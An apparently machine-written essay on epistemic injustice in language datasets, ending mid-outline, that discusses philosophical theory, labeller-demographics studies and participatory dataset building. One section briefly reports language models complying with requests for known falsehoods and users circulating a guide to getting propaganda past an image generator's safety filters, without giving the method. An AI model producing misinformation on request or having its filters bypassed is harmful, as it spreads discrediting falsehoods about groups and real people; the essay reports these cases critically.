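# What epistemic justice requires of language datasets beyond demographic representation

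## What epistemic injustice is and how a dataset can cause it

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. People commit it when they disbelieve a speaker because of who she is. It can also happen when a society's shared vocabulary has no words for what some of its members go through, even if no one disbelieves them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term in 2007. Black feminist scholars such as Patricia Hill Collins had already written about many of the same ideas, and critics have faulted Fricker for giving them too little credit. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) repeats this criticism but still builds on her account.

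A language dataset is a collection of texts or recordings, often with labels attached, that developers use to train or test language software. Chatbots, translation systems and tools that hide abusive comments all depend on them. People who worry that a dataset is unfair usually turn to demographic representation, which means matching the mix of speakers or labellers (the people who assign the labels) to the population on traits such as gender, race, age or country. But the people in a balanced pool may still be wronged as knowers, meaning treated unfairly in their capacity as people who know things.

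### Disbelief and missing concepts

Fricker takes her main example of unjust disbelief from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In an Alabama courtroom in 1935, a young black man, Tom Robinson, stands trial for raping a white girl. Her attacker led with his left fist, and an old accident has disabled Robinson's left arm, but the all-white jury still convicts him. For Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, it matters that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, rather than privately thinking him innocent. They believe it because they cannot hear a black man as truthful against a white accuser. When Robinson explains that he used to help the girl with her chores because he felt sorry for her, his honest answer ruins his defense, because white people in Alabama did not accept a black man pitying a white woman.

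Testimonial injustice is giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of an identity prejudice, which is a prejudice against people as members of a social group. The speaker suffers a credibility deficit, meaning that the hearer believes them less than the evidence supports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that an identity prejudice resists counter-evidence because its holder has some bad feeling invested in it, and that it need not be a conscious belief. Fricker's example is a feminist who sincerely believes in equality but still finds female politicians hard to trust.

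Missing concepts cause a different harm, which Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice (hermeneutics is the study of interpretation). People suffer it when they cannot understand or communicate their experience because shared concepts were formed without their group. Carmita Wood was an administrator in Cornell University's nuclear physics department before anyone spoke of "sexual harassment". A senior academic repeatedly molested her. She developed chronic neck and back pain, and resigned when she did not get the transfer she had asked for. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she gave her reasons for leaving as personal, and the office turned her down. She later found a group of women with similar stories, and together they came up with the term she had lacked.

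Everyone lacks words for something, so the last clause of that definition is what makes the lack an injustice. Wood's case was unjust because of hermeneutical marginalisation, the position of a group that has less than an equal part in making the concepts everybody uses. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, explains how this happened to women of Wood's generation, who were largely shut out of journalism, politics, law and universities, where public meanings were made. The two forms of epistemic injustice also reinforce each other, because a group that nobody believes contributes few shared concepts, and people who lack shared concepts sound less believable. Several later commentators doubt that Wood failed to understand her own experience. She went looking for a feminist group, so she can hardly have been wholly unaware of what had happened to her. It is safer to claim that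 she could not make the benefits office understand.

Fricker distinguished both wrongs from an unfair distribution of books, schooling or expert advice. She argued that credibility is not generally scarce, unlike wealth and health care, which people compete for and which therefore raise the question of who should get how much. A hearer who believes one witness can still believe the next, and should give each as much credibility as the evidence supports. Robinson's complaint is that he was given less than that, not that he was given less than the other witnesses. David Coady objected in 2010 that a person who unjustly gets too little education is also wronged as a knower, and Fricker came to agree. She now recognizes distributive epistemic injustice as well, and calls her original pair discriminatory. The distinction still matters for datasets because demographic representation is a distributive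 remedy. It allocates places in a pool but doesn't ensure that the people who fill them are believed.

### Institutions, silences and explanatory labour

Fricker's first remedy was for hearers to develop the virtue of noticing their prejudices and correcting for them. Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, thought that individual virtue would not be enough and asked what justice would require of whole systems for gathering and assessing testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of the mechanisms she had in mind: ethnocentrism, a bias in favour of one's own group, and "shared reality bias", the tendency of people who interact often to converge in how they see things. Neither requires hostility, and the second helps teams work together. But where advantaged and disadvantaged groups live and work apart, the advantaged end up unable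 to understand what the disadvantaged say. A team of dataset builders (the people who decide what a dataset contains and what its labels are) who share an office, a first language and a type of degree would fit this description fairly well. Anderson's remedy is integration, which means mixing the people who do the inquiring.

Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) starts from the speaker's dependence on her audience, and defines epistemic violence as the failure of hearers, out of "pernicious ignorance", to meet that dependence. An interview with Dotson in The Feminist Wire quotes her definitions of two ways this happens. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as a knower. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits her testimony to what she thinks her audience can competently take in. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial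 smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts*, uses smothering to explain why ill people who have lived with domestic abuse may keep it from their doctors, because misunderstanding is likely and its consequences could be serious. This should unsettle anyone who works with recorded language, because a transcript of the consultation would look complete despite the omission.

Carmita Wood's group had to invent its concept, but marginalised groups often already have the concepts they need, and the problem is that other people don't use them. Gaile Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), calls one version of this willful hermeneutical ignorance. Kim Hall, in *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice*, edited by Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus (2017), summarises it as a refusal by dominant knowers to let the knowledge of marginal ones inform how they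 interpret the world. Dotson's term "contributory injustice" describes a similar problem from the speaker's side, since a hearer who will not use her concepts blocks what she could contribute. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, replies that her account had always left room for groups with their own concepts. In her example, white Britons after the war discussed Caribbean immigration in terms of "acceptance" and "rejection", while the immigrants' children saw the issue as citizenship, which they already had. Dataset builders could easily miss Fricker's further caution that a group may have reasons to keep its concepts to itself for a while, because the wider climate is hostile or because the ideas need time to develop in safety.

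A hearer can also wrong someone while collecting everything she has to offer. According to Maitra, Fricker holds that part of the harm of testimonial injustice is that it treats the speaker as a mere source of information instead of a subject of knowledge. Unlike a thermometer, a person can query the question, give reasons or decline to answer. Pohlhaus has since argued that the relation between a subject and an "other" describes this harm better than the idea of treating someone as a thing. Emmalon Davis describes how a flattering stereotype can raise someone's credibility and still confine her, because listeners will take from her only the contributions that fit the stereotype. A dataset builder who recruits one person to supply "the Nigerian view" comes close to both treating her as a mere source and confining her to a stereotype.

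Epistemic exploitation, a term from Nora Berenstain, happens when members of a privileged group press members of a marginalised one to explain the oppression they live under. This work is tiring and usually unpaid and unrecognised, and people who refuse to do it look hostile. More consultation may therefore not always be more just. A community that has already explained its objections to four research teams may reasonably experience a fifth invitation as part of this exploitation.

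### From task to release

Suppose a company wants software to hide abusive comments on its forum. Someone first defines the task, meaning what the software should do and for whom. Someone then chooses the categories, perhaps just "abusive" and "not abusive", and writes instructions for applying them. The builders gather texts, say fifty thousand old comments, and discard what they regard as junk. They hire labellers, and five of them judge each comment. The builders then combine the five labels into one, usually by majority vote, a step called aggregation. Finally, the company releases the dataset, inside the firm or to the public, and other people train and test software on it. Collections for pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model on raw text, mostly skip the labelling. The main steps are then choosing texts and applying the pretraining filter, a word list or classifier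 that removes text before a model learns from it.

Anderson's worry applies most directly at the task stage, when a small group of similar people decides that abuse is the problem and that hiding comments is the answer. Members of a community whose posts moderators already delete too often might have said that the problem was deletion. Their view was missing because nobody asked them, not because anyone disbelieved them. If the builders do ask, Berenstain's worry applies instead, because people may spend hours explaining their views without changing the decision.

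Hermeneutical injustice in a dataset arises most naturally from its categories. Fricker gives the example of Joe in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who is being stalked and could explain this to almost anyone except the police, whose form has no box for it. Joe is a comfortable middle-class man, and his problem is an isolated one. The gap follows a pattern when two people from a marginalised group trade a reclaimed insult as a joke and the only available labels are "abusive" and "not abusive". If the dataset's builders have heard the explanation and keep the two labels because they are simpler, Pohlhaus's description begins to fit. Speakers of entire languages can face a similar injustice through language modelling bias, in which a technology's design represents some languages less accurately than others and speakers of those languages must adapt to it.

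Choosing texts for a dataset carries over the silences Dotson describes. People who expect ridicule or punishment write less, or write blandly, so even a faithful sample of a forum contains only what its members thought was safe to post. Filtering then removes more writing, and audits of real filters have found that they discard harmless text by and about minorities.

Labelling involves speakers and hearers in roughly Fricker's sense, because a labeller tells the builder what a comment means. Builders commonly check labellers against answers fixed in advance, and a labeller who knows a dialect better than whoever fixed the answers will look careless. If the builder trusts her less because of assumptions about people who speak that way, she suffers classic testimonial injustice. A worker who notices that unusual answers lose her the next job may start to give the usual ones, which would be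 testimonial smothering. The mere-source problem is nearly routine here, since the interface accepts a label but has no field for "this question makes no sense". Even the questionnaire about the labellers themselves can do harm, because demographic balancing relies on sorting people into categories. In the handbook edited by Kidd and colleagues, Hall argues that compelling people to place themselves in a category of gender or sexuality is itself an injustice.

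Aggregation can then erase a correct minority judgement. Suppose three labellers call the joking insult abusive and the two who belong to the community call it friendly. With a majority vote, the released file records only "abusive". Being outvoted is not in itself an injustice. Whether the two knew better is a question of evidence, and standpoint theorists, who hold that some social positions give a better view of some facts, have written much about it. But a rule that ignores why people disagreed can match credibility to the evidence only by luck.

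Once the dataset is released, all this becomes hard to change. Later users see one label per comment and treat it as the correct answer when they test their software. Someone who knows a label is wrong then has to persuade people who never met the labellers, and often has no address to write to.

### Four forms in generative AI

Kay and colleagues study effects further downstream. They adapt Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound, and distinguish four forms.

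The first is amplified testimonial injustice, in which a model picks up socially biased views from its training data and repeats them at scale. Their example comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In January 2023 its staff gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a hundred prompts asking for known falsehoods, and the model complied with 80. In March GPT-4 complied with all of them. One falsehood, that parents bereaved by the 2018 Parkland school shooting were hired actors, discredits the parents' testimony. This differs from Fricker's account in that the parents lose credibility in this way only if readers first give too much of it to the model.

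Manipulative testimonial injustice occurs when people deliberately use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group. For example, users of the message board 4chan circulated a guide to getting racist and antisemitic propaganda past the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, and investigators at Bellingcat reproduced the results.

The term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" describes output that erases or misportrays people because the model lacks the cultural understanding to represent them accurately. When prompted for group selfies from different periods of history, the image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the same broad American grin, and showed Spanish conquistadors smiling beside Aztecs.

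The last form, hermeneutical access injustice, is unequal access to information through AI. Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 about particular airstrikes in several languages. Its death tolls for Israeli strikes were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew. For a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish fighters, its figures were lower on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, the northern Kurdish language.

The models in these examples all date from 2023 or earlier, so their percentages should not be applied to current systems. The NewsGuard test also measured whether models complied with requests for propaganda, which Kay and colleagues admit was simulated misinformation rather than an authentic case of injustice. The list is still useful to a dataset builder because the four forms have different causes. Amplification and access depend heavily on which texts, in which languages, went into training.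 The American smile also depends largely on the training data, although Kay and colleagues attribute it to a deeper limit, which is that models have no bodies or lived culture. The 4chan images exist chiefly because people wanted them, and a better choice of training texts would not have changed what those people wanted.

### Can a dataset wrong anyone?

If epistemic injustice is something a prejudiced hearer does to a speaker, it is hard to see how a dataset could commit it, because word lists and majority votes can't hold prejudices or listen to anyone.

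Fricker's own account supports the objection. She imagines an ethicist who, in conversation, mistakes a fellow ethicist for a medic because a university website lists him under medical sciences, and so gives his opinions on moral philosophy less weight than they deserve. Fricker grants that he has suffered a credibility deficit but denies that he has suffered a testimonial injustice, even if the mistake came from a "hopelessly careless web search". For her, the "ethical poison" has to come from the hearer's judgement. Much of what goes wrong in datasets resembles the careless search, as when somebody copies a list of banned words from an older project without ever reading it.

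The objection about the software's state of mind does not apply to hermeneutical injustice, because this form does not require a culprit. Fricker calls it "a purely structural phenomenon with no individual perpetrator" and for that reason asks for changes to policies and institutions. The conditions for it are met if a set of labels has no place for what a group's members mean, the group had no part in drawing up the labels, and a member now needs to explain why her post should not have disappeared.

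Unjust disbelief is a harder case, and structural accounts have to broaden Fricker's definition to cover it. Maitra makes the best case for doing so. Simon, a white businessman, lives in a segregated society whose schools teach black children little more than basic reading and arithmetic. Arthur, who is black, has taught himself accounting and applies to Simon for a job. Simon relies on a generalisation that is accurate in his world and does not believe Arthur can do the work. By stipulation, Simon has no prejudice of his own. Arthur loses this job and will presumably lose the next one in the same way, and the harms match those in Fricker's central cases. Maitra tentatively concludes that this can be called testimonial injustice, since the prejudice is in the social structure and Simon passes it on. A classifier that has learned from averages applies generalisations to individuals in the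 same way, but to far more people.

Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, applies this sort of thinking directly to machine learning. He describes systems such as search engines as epistemically conformist, in that they treat information as relevant because it is statistically dominant. He concedes that attributing attitudes to machines is contentious but says an analogy is enough, since prejudice in his cases has less to do with anyone's convictions than with "structural flaws of one's epistemic environment". Such systems neglect whatever is rare, including the views of neo-Nazis, so the argument needs evidence that marginalised people's views are rare in the data. Miragoli cites figures on who writes online. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men, and surveys of Wikipedia's contributors put the share of women and girls at between 8.8 and 15 per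 cent. Applying the argument to another collection of texts would require separate evidence.

The other reply concerns the people who built the dataset rather than the machine. They chose the word list, fixed the reference answers and adopted the majority rule, so the question is what they owed, and to whom. Maitra narrows this duty. Her character Zara skims the news and deletes an article as soon as its author says he supports the Tea Party, a right-wing American movement. Zara's thinking is unfair, but she does not wrong the writer, because she never owed him a hearing. Jurors did owe Tom Robinson a hearing, because they had taken on that role. A builder who hires labellers or consults a community has surely taken on a role like the juror's, and has also asked for the testimony. A builder who copies a stranger's blog post from the web is closer to Zara. But Maitra mentions a second possible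 ground for the duty, which is how much the speaker has at stake. Where the software will determine whose posts stay visible, that ground may extend the duty to strangers as well.

On Maitra's account, carelessness is not always an excuse. She imagines David, who thinks black people are lazy because of what he has seen in his own apartment building. He would change his mind if he met his other black neighbours, but he avoids them because he does not much like black people. Maitra counts his view as prejudiced even though he has never resisted counter-evidence, because he arranges not to come across any. A builder who could check in an afternoon what a filter removes, but doesn't because the people concerned hardly matter to him, is like David. One who never thought of checking is like Fricker's ethicist, at least until somebody tells him. Fricker also holds that someone culpable for their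 part in a broader injustice is the perpetrator of that part only, so a builder is not responsible for the whole history behind a biased collection.

The term fits some cases badly. Random labelling errors are innocent mistakes, however many there are. A filter that discards a web page excludes its author's contribution without disbelieving the author, so any wrong is closer to marginalisation. Kay and colleagues' access injustice is largely an unequal supply of good information. In 2007 Fricker would have set this aside as a matter of distribution, but later she would have accepted it as distributive epistemic injustice. Using the broad sense does little harm as long as we remember which sense we mean, because the remedies differ. An unequal supply calls for more and better text in the neglected language, while a labeller whose answer is discounted needs somebody to take it seriously.

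## Why demographic balance is not enough

Builders have good reasons to start with demographic balance. Nobody can give fair credit to a group that has no one in the pool. Balance is also easy to check from outside, because a company can publish the share of women among its labellers, while its claim that it listened to a community is hard to verify.

### The case for balance

On average, people from different groups do judge the same material differently. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked people how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images. The 637 raters came in near-equal numbers from thirty groups, each a combination of gender, age band and ethnicity. If we draw one woman's rating and one man's at random, the probability that the woman's is higher is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and white raters the figure is 0.57. For the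 youngest and oldest age bands it is 0.503, which is statistically significant but hardly matters.

Some combinations of traits set raters apart more than single traits did. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12 and Generation Z raters 1.04, but Black Generation Z raters scored 1.39. A dataset builder who balances race and age separately may end up with very few raters from this combined group. The study covers pictures rather than text. It also favoured pictures on which trained raters had already disagreed, so the gaps may be wider than in an ordinary sample.

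An unbalanced pool of labellers also distorts the models trained on its labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed this by simulation in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They took 3,000 tweets that many people had already labelled as offensive or not, and simulated a population split evenly between people slower and quicker to see offence. One training set had six labellers from each group per tweet, and another had six from the slower group but only three from the quicker one. Models trained on the unbalanced set gave worse estimates of the share of people who found a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two groups' judgments diverged. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions hardly changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

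The remedy is to weight each kind of labeller by its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. The slower kind gets 0.5 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75 and the quicker kind 0.5 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5, twice as much, so Eckman and colleagues entered each of the quicker kind's labels twice. For offensive language, this brought the error down to about the level of the balanced pool. For hate speech, which was rare in the tweets, it helped only on the most disputed tweets. Eckman and colleagues built the group difference into the simulation, so the result shows what imbalance does if groups differ, but not how much they differ. It also shows how little balance can involve, since the three quicker labellers gained weight without anyone asking them anything further.

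"Balance" has two meanings here, and the difference matters for small groups. Rastogi and colleagues recruited equal numbers from every group, while Eckman and colleagues matched the population. A pool that matches the census perfectly can still leave most comments without a labeller from a small community. Suppose a community makes up 5 per cent of the population, and five labellers drawn in proportion judge each comment. The chance that none of the five belongs to the community is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77 per cent, and its members would form a majority on roughly one comment in 860.

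### How much group membership explains

The case for balance rests on the idea that a labeller's group tells us a good deal about her judgement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much, using three collections in which many people had judged each item. DICES contains conversations with chatbots, rated for safety, with 81 labels per item on average. D3CODE contains online comments rated by people in 21 countries, with about 33 labels each. POPQUORN contains Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, with about nine. Wang and colleagues treat every judgement as a sum:

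judgement = baseline + demographic deviation + residual

The baseline is how a broad pool of people would see the text. The demographic deviation is how far people with the labeller's demographic profile tend to depart from that baseline on that text. The residual is whatever is left, which may reflect the labeller's own history, taste or mood at the time.

Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic axis, such as gender or age, explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation among labels for the same item in D3CODE, 2.6 per cent in POPQUORN or 1.7 per cent in DICES. When they compared labellers in pairs, any two agreed between 63 and 71 per cent of the time, and whether they shared a demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

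A second estimate is of the same order. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed labels for sexism in English and Spanish tweets. They attributed about 8 per cent of the variance to the labellers' demographics and far more to what the tweets said. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 8 per cent covers five traits together and is a share of all the variation, including differences between tweets.

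In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined which features of labellers and texts are associated with harsher ratings. Their statistical model gives each labeller a separate level of strictness and each text a separate baseline, and it shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero. In POPQUORN and the hate speech dataset MHS, no labeller characteristic had an effect on its own that remained after this shrinkage. Most of the remaining effects concerned wording, such as the number of negative or hateful words.

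Some characteristics did matter in combination. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older labellers' ratings more than younger labellers' ratings. In MHS, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite patterns together and show little effect.

Attitudes did better than demographics in the other two collections. In a collection of toxic comments, the effect of labellers' views on whether a comment should be removed survived in every subset that Maurer and colleagues tested. But "should this be removed?" is nearly the same question as "is this toxic?", so one answer hardly explains the other. In D3CODE, labellers who put a high moral value on protecting people from harm rated comments differently from the rest, and this difference appeared in both groups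 when Maurer and colleagues split the labellers in half at random. Only about half of all the surviving effects appeared in both groups, though the groups had similar demographics. Two pools that meet the same quota can therefore produce noticeably different labels.

A demographic effect that loses statistical significance may still exist. Maurer and colleagues reran an earlier analysis of POPQUORN that had found significant differences by race and age. In that analysis, Black labellers rated comments 0.18 points higher than the reference group on a five-point scale. Once the model allowed for how strict each labeller was, the estimate was 0.19, but its standard error had more than tripled and the result was no longer significant. The earlier analysis had treated fifty labels from one person much like labels from fifty people. All 13,000 labels came from only 262 people, which is too few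 to settle whether race affects the ratings.

### A small share and a large gap

Explained variance is a squared quantity, so a figure of six per cent can reflect a sizeable difference between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size judge a comment, and half of all the labellers call it abusive. If the groups' rates of calling it abusive differ by d, one group's rate is 0.5 + d/2 and the other's is 0.5 − d/2.

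A yes-or-no label with an overall rate of 50 per cent has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 1/4. Each group's rate lies d/2 away from the overall rate, so the variance between the groups is d²/4. Dividing the second by the first gives the share that group membership explains:

share explained = (d²/4) ÷ (1/4) = d²

A share of 6.2 per cent therefore corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points, the square root of 0.062. About 62 per cent of one group would call the comment abusive, against 38 per cent of the other, so the two groups would reach opposite verdicts if they voted separately. The shares for POPQUORN and DICES correspond to gaps of about 16 and 13 points.

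The agreement figure also needs interpreting. If two equally sized groups differ by d in the rate at which they call something offensive, pairs from the same group agree more often than mixed pairs by exactly d². A 3.1-point difference in agreement is therefore consistent with a gap of about 18 points in that rate.

None of these gaps was measured on a real comment. The 6.2 per cent describes a whole dataset, Wang and colleagues do not say which demographic axis it refers to, and an axis such as country has far more than two groups. An average over a dataset can also hide a large gap on a few comments. Suppose that opinion on every comment is evenly split overall, and that nine comments in ten are ordinary rudeness on which the groups do not differ. The tenth, perhaps a reclaimed insult, could then have a gap of 79 points, and the average share would still be 6.2 per cent.

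The problem is worse for small groups. If one labeller in twenty belongs to a certain community, every member calls a comment abusive, and everyone else splits evenly, then membership explains less than 5 per cent of the variance in the labels. Anyone who used explained variance to decide which groups deserve attention would tend to drop the smallest ones first.

### From the group to the person

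Even a large gap between groups is weak evidence about any one member. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about their groups. In the example with the 25-point gap, someone who guesses that a labeller will say "abusive", knowing only that she comes from the stricter group, is wrong about 38 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

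*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much demographics help predict individuals' labels. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on five labelling tasks, including the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations. Giving the model each labeller's age, gender, race and education somewhat improved its predictions for people whose labels it had already seen. Giving it an identification number for each labeller instead improved them much more, and adding the four traits to the number made no substantial difference. The traits barely helped it predict the labels of people it had never seen.

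The first improvement came mostly from labellers whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared, so the traits identified them as individuals. There was no consistent gain for labellers with common combinations. The question is still open, because all the labellers lived in the United States and, as Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge, Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that traits helped more than identification numbers.

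Knowing more about people does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict Reddit users' verdicts on other people's quarrels from what the users had written about themselves. Predictions based on a varied selection of personal statements were worse than those based on a larger, unfiltered sample of the users' comments.

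Groups do nonetheless differ. Wang and colleagues had language models predict labels with and without the labeller's profile. The profile made almost no difference to predictions of individual labels, with balanced accuracy at about 0.59 either way. It improved predictions of each group's average judgement, reducing the squared error from 0.26 to about 0.23. The improvement was clearest for the average judgement of the whole pool, where the error fell from 0.19 to about 0.13 and the correlation with the true averages rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.54. These figures are for models that received only instructions, but models that Wang and colleagues trained for the task showed the same pattern.

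If the residuals of n people are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. Averaging over more people therefore cancels out personal quirks but preserves any leaning the group shares. This removes much of the noise that had hidden the effect of demographics, though it doesn't make demographics more informative.

Part of the gain had less to do with any particular group. Without profiles, the models overestimated consensus. They predicted that 37 per cent of the items would offend fewer than one person in ten, but only 17 per cent did. With profiles, the estimate fell to about 26 per cent. Wang and colleagues also noticed a danger in one model's written explanation, which included the suggestion that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence. A model that applies this generalisation to an individual labeller commits the ecological fallacy.

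Builders can make this mistake without any software, by reading one person's rating as the view of a whole group. Each picture in the study by Rastogi and colleagues received about 32 ratings, or roughly one from each of the 30 groups. On any given picture, a single person may stand for all South Asian women aged 44 or over. The ratings are useful when pooled over hundreds of pictures, but reading one of them as "the South Asian women's view" would be unreliable, and it would also wrong the rater by treating her as a specimen.

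### Balanced raters and narrow choices

Even a demographically balanced pool of raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. Developers commonly teach a chatbot what people like by showing raters several replies to a message, usually written by a language model, and recording which one they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the replies are secular, religious raters can only pick the one they mind least, and the dataset will record it as their preference.

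Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples matched to each country's population. They offered participants replies that differed along two dimensions from a long-running international survey of values: traditional and religious versus secular, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same messages in English, nearly all their replies leaned secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. Four replies drawn from a model in the usual way included at least one traditional reply just 15 per cent of the time.

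Zhang and colleagues then tested what a model could learn from such replies. They used PRISM, an existing collection built with demographic balance in mind, and replaced the human choices with those of an AI judge that always looked for the reply closest to one chosen value, so that the raters could not be the reason for a poor result. Models trained further on the original replies expressed the chosen value better than their starting versions only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The researchers next changed only the options, asking a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values". After training on those, the success rate rose to between roughly 70 and 90 per cent. The remedy has limits, since the researchers chose the two dimensions and raters still have to pick from replies that somebody else supplied.

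The anthropologist Anna Tsing distinguishes scalable diversity, which an existing standard can take in without changing, from meaningful diversity, which changes things, including the standard. For example, English has one word for "cousin", while a speaker in South India may have to choose among sixteen, depending on gender, age and the side of the family, and politeness requires the right one. Suppose a builder starts a multilingual dictionary from a list of English concepts and recruits South Indian speakers to fill it in. They will have to fill a single slot for "cousin", so the project includes them but loses the distinctions they would have brought. Meaningful diversity would mean changing the list, even though most of the new entries would have no English equivalent.

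Companies often settle for variety in a few easily counted traits, such as gender, race and age, which Ruha Benjamin more harshly calls "cosmetic diversity". The charge would be unfair to much of the work on balanced pools. Eckman and colleagues could reweight labels, and Wang and colleagues could compare groups, only because everyone had answered the same question. Using a fixed standard to allow comparison is reasonable when the question suits the people who have to answer it. When it doesn't, a balanced pool will still produce a tidy set of answers, and the problem may go unnoticed.

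### What a quota can repair

If the company that wants to hide abusive comments on its forum has mostly young men as labellers, a quota can bring in the people who are missing. This can correct a model that underestimates how many users take offence. It can also reveal that two groups disagree about a certain kind of comment, if enough members of each group judge every such comment and the company keeps each person's label instead of only the majority vote.

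A demographic quota does not change the question labellers are asked. Users who object to their posts being deleted cannot say so if they can only answer "abusive" or "not abusive". A quota also does not add missing concepts. If the form has no option for a friendly use of an insult, ten labellers who recognise that use cannot record it any more than two can, and their agreement on the nearest available label may make the dataset look more reliable than it is.

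Demographic balance also doesn't give raters the power to object. The rating form can help a little. Rastogi and colleagues let raters answer "unsure" and collected 5,372 written comments. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues later published, raters explained their reasons for 44 per cent of the choices. A dataset builder who reads these remarks may learn that the question was a bad one. But the builder decides whether to read them and whether to change anything, and a rater with fifty pictures to get through has little reason to explain an objection at length.

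A more varied pool of labellers will probably contain more people who notice such problems, as a defender of quotas could argue. That is a good reason to ask labellers what they noticed, and a better reason to seek variety among the people who write the question, which is closer to the integration Anderson asked for. But balance among those writers is vulnerable to elite capture, where the best-connected members of a group take the available places and speak mainly for themselves.

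## Deciding whether to build and who shares the decision

Somebody decides that a dataset should exist, and what it is for, before its builder sets a quota for labellers. The builder therefore needs to ask first whose problem the dataset addresses and whether those people want it.

### Whose problem it is

Researchers often start from their own curiosity. In *Building Better*, Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024) surveyed 81 people who work on technology for languages with little data. Scientific interest was a motive for 81 per cent of them, and the wish to build language tools for 72 per cent. Neither is a bad motive, and many respondents worked on their own languages. But among those who had taken up the work because existing resources were poor, 54 per cent complained that the available tools did not match what users needed. A community whose children are losing its language may not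 need a chatbot but may want recordings for the school.

A builder can also consult widely and still leave out the people the system affects. Since 2016, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone phones the child welfare hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines the county's documents about the software. The county reported six meetings held specifically to gather the community's views. The "external stakeholders" it named were mostly professionals, such as caseworkers, service providers, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose records went into the software do not appear as participants in any of the documents. Other researchers who talked to affected families heard the objection that the software treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. The county's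 ethical review discussed how accurately the software predicted maltreatment but did not address whether poverty should count at all.

Someone building a language dataset could easily do the same, for example by asking interpreters and teachers whether migrants would mind having their phone calls recorded.

### Refusal and unrecorded speech

The people concerned may refuse a dataset altogether, or accept it but object to who would build it. In 2018 Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build a speech recogniser. They then kept the recordings from outside companies. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) explains that the speakers did not want people with no connection to the language to shape its future. They did not object to the technology itself, but wanted Māori to build it and to benefit from it first.

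Some speech may be better left unrecorded. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) explains why queer speakers in particular might hesitate to be recorded. A voice can identify the speaker, and a gender label attached to the recording can reveal that they are trans or non-binary. Developers have already claimed to build "gaydar" software that detects people's sexuality, and others have used location data to target clinics that treat trans patients. An interview about queer life would be valuable training material, but speakers would be especially reluctant to let a stranger hear it.

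Leaving people unrecorded can also harm them. Sheppard and colleagues describe a test of speech recognisers on speakers who had listed their gender as male, female or other. Some models worked best for men and some for women, but none worked best for the third group. That group had between 8 and 86 speakers per language, so the result is preliminary, and finding out how bad the problem is would require more recordings. Builders also should not assume that vulnerable people want their recordings kept private. In StammerTalk, a project for Chinese speakers started by speech researchers who stammer, members of the community argued for making the recordings public. In a later survey, contributors described the work as empowering.

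One person's consent is not enough to justify building a dataset, because the dataset can affect people who are not in it. For example, someone could train a classifier on recordings of a few hundred queer volunteers and then run it on anyone's voice. But a group's refusal also binds members who would have liked software that recognizes their speech. Leaving speech unrecorded makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible and reach people who never agreed to it, and the benefit is small or available some other way. Fricker's point that a group may have reasons to keep its concepts to itself for a while also applies to recordings, so builders should be ready to wait if a group asks them to.

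### From Scandinavian unions to Arnstein's ladder

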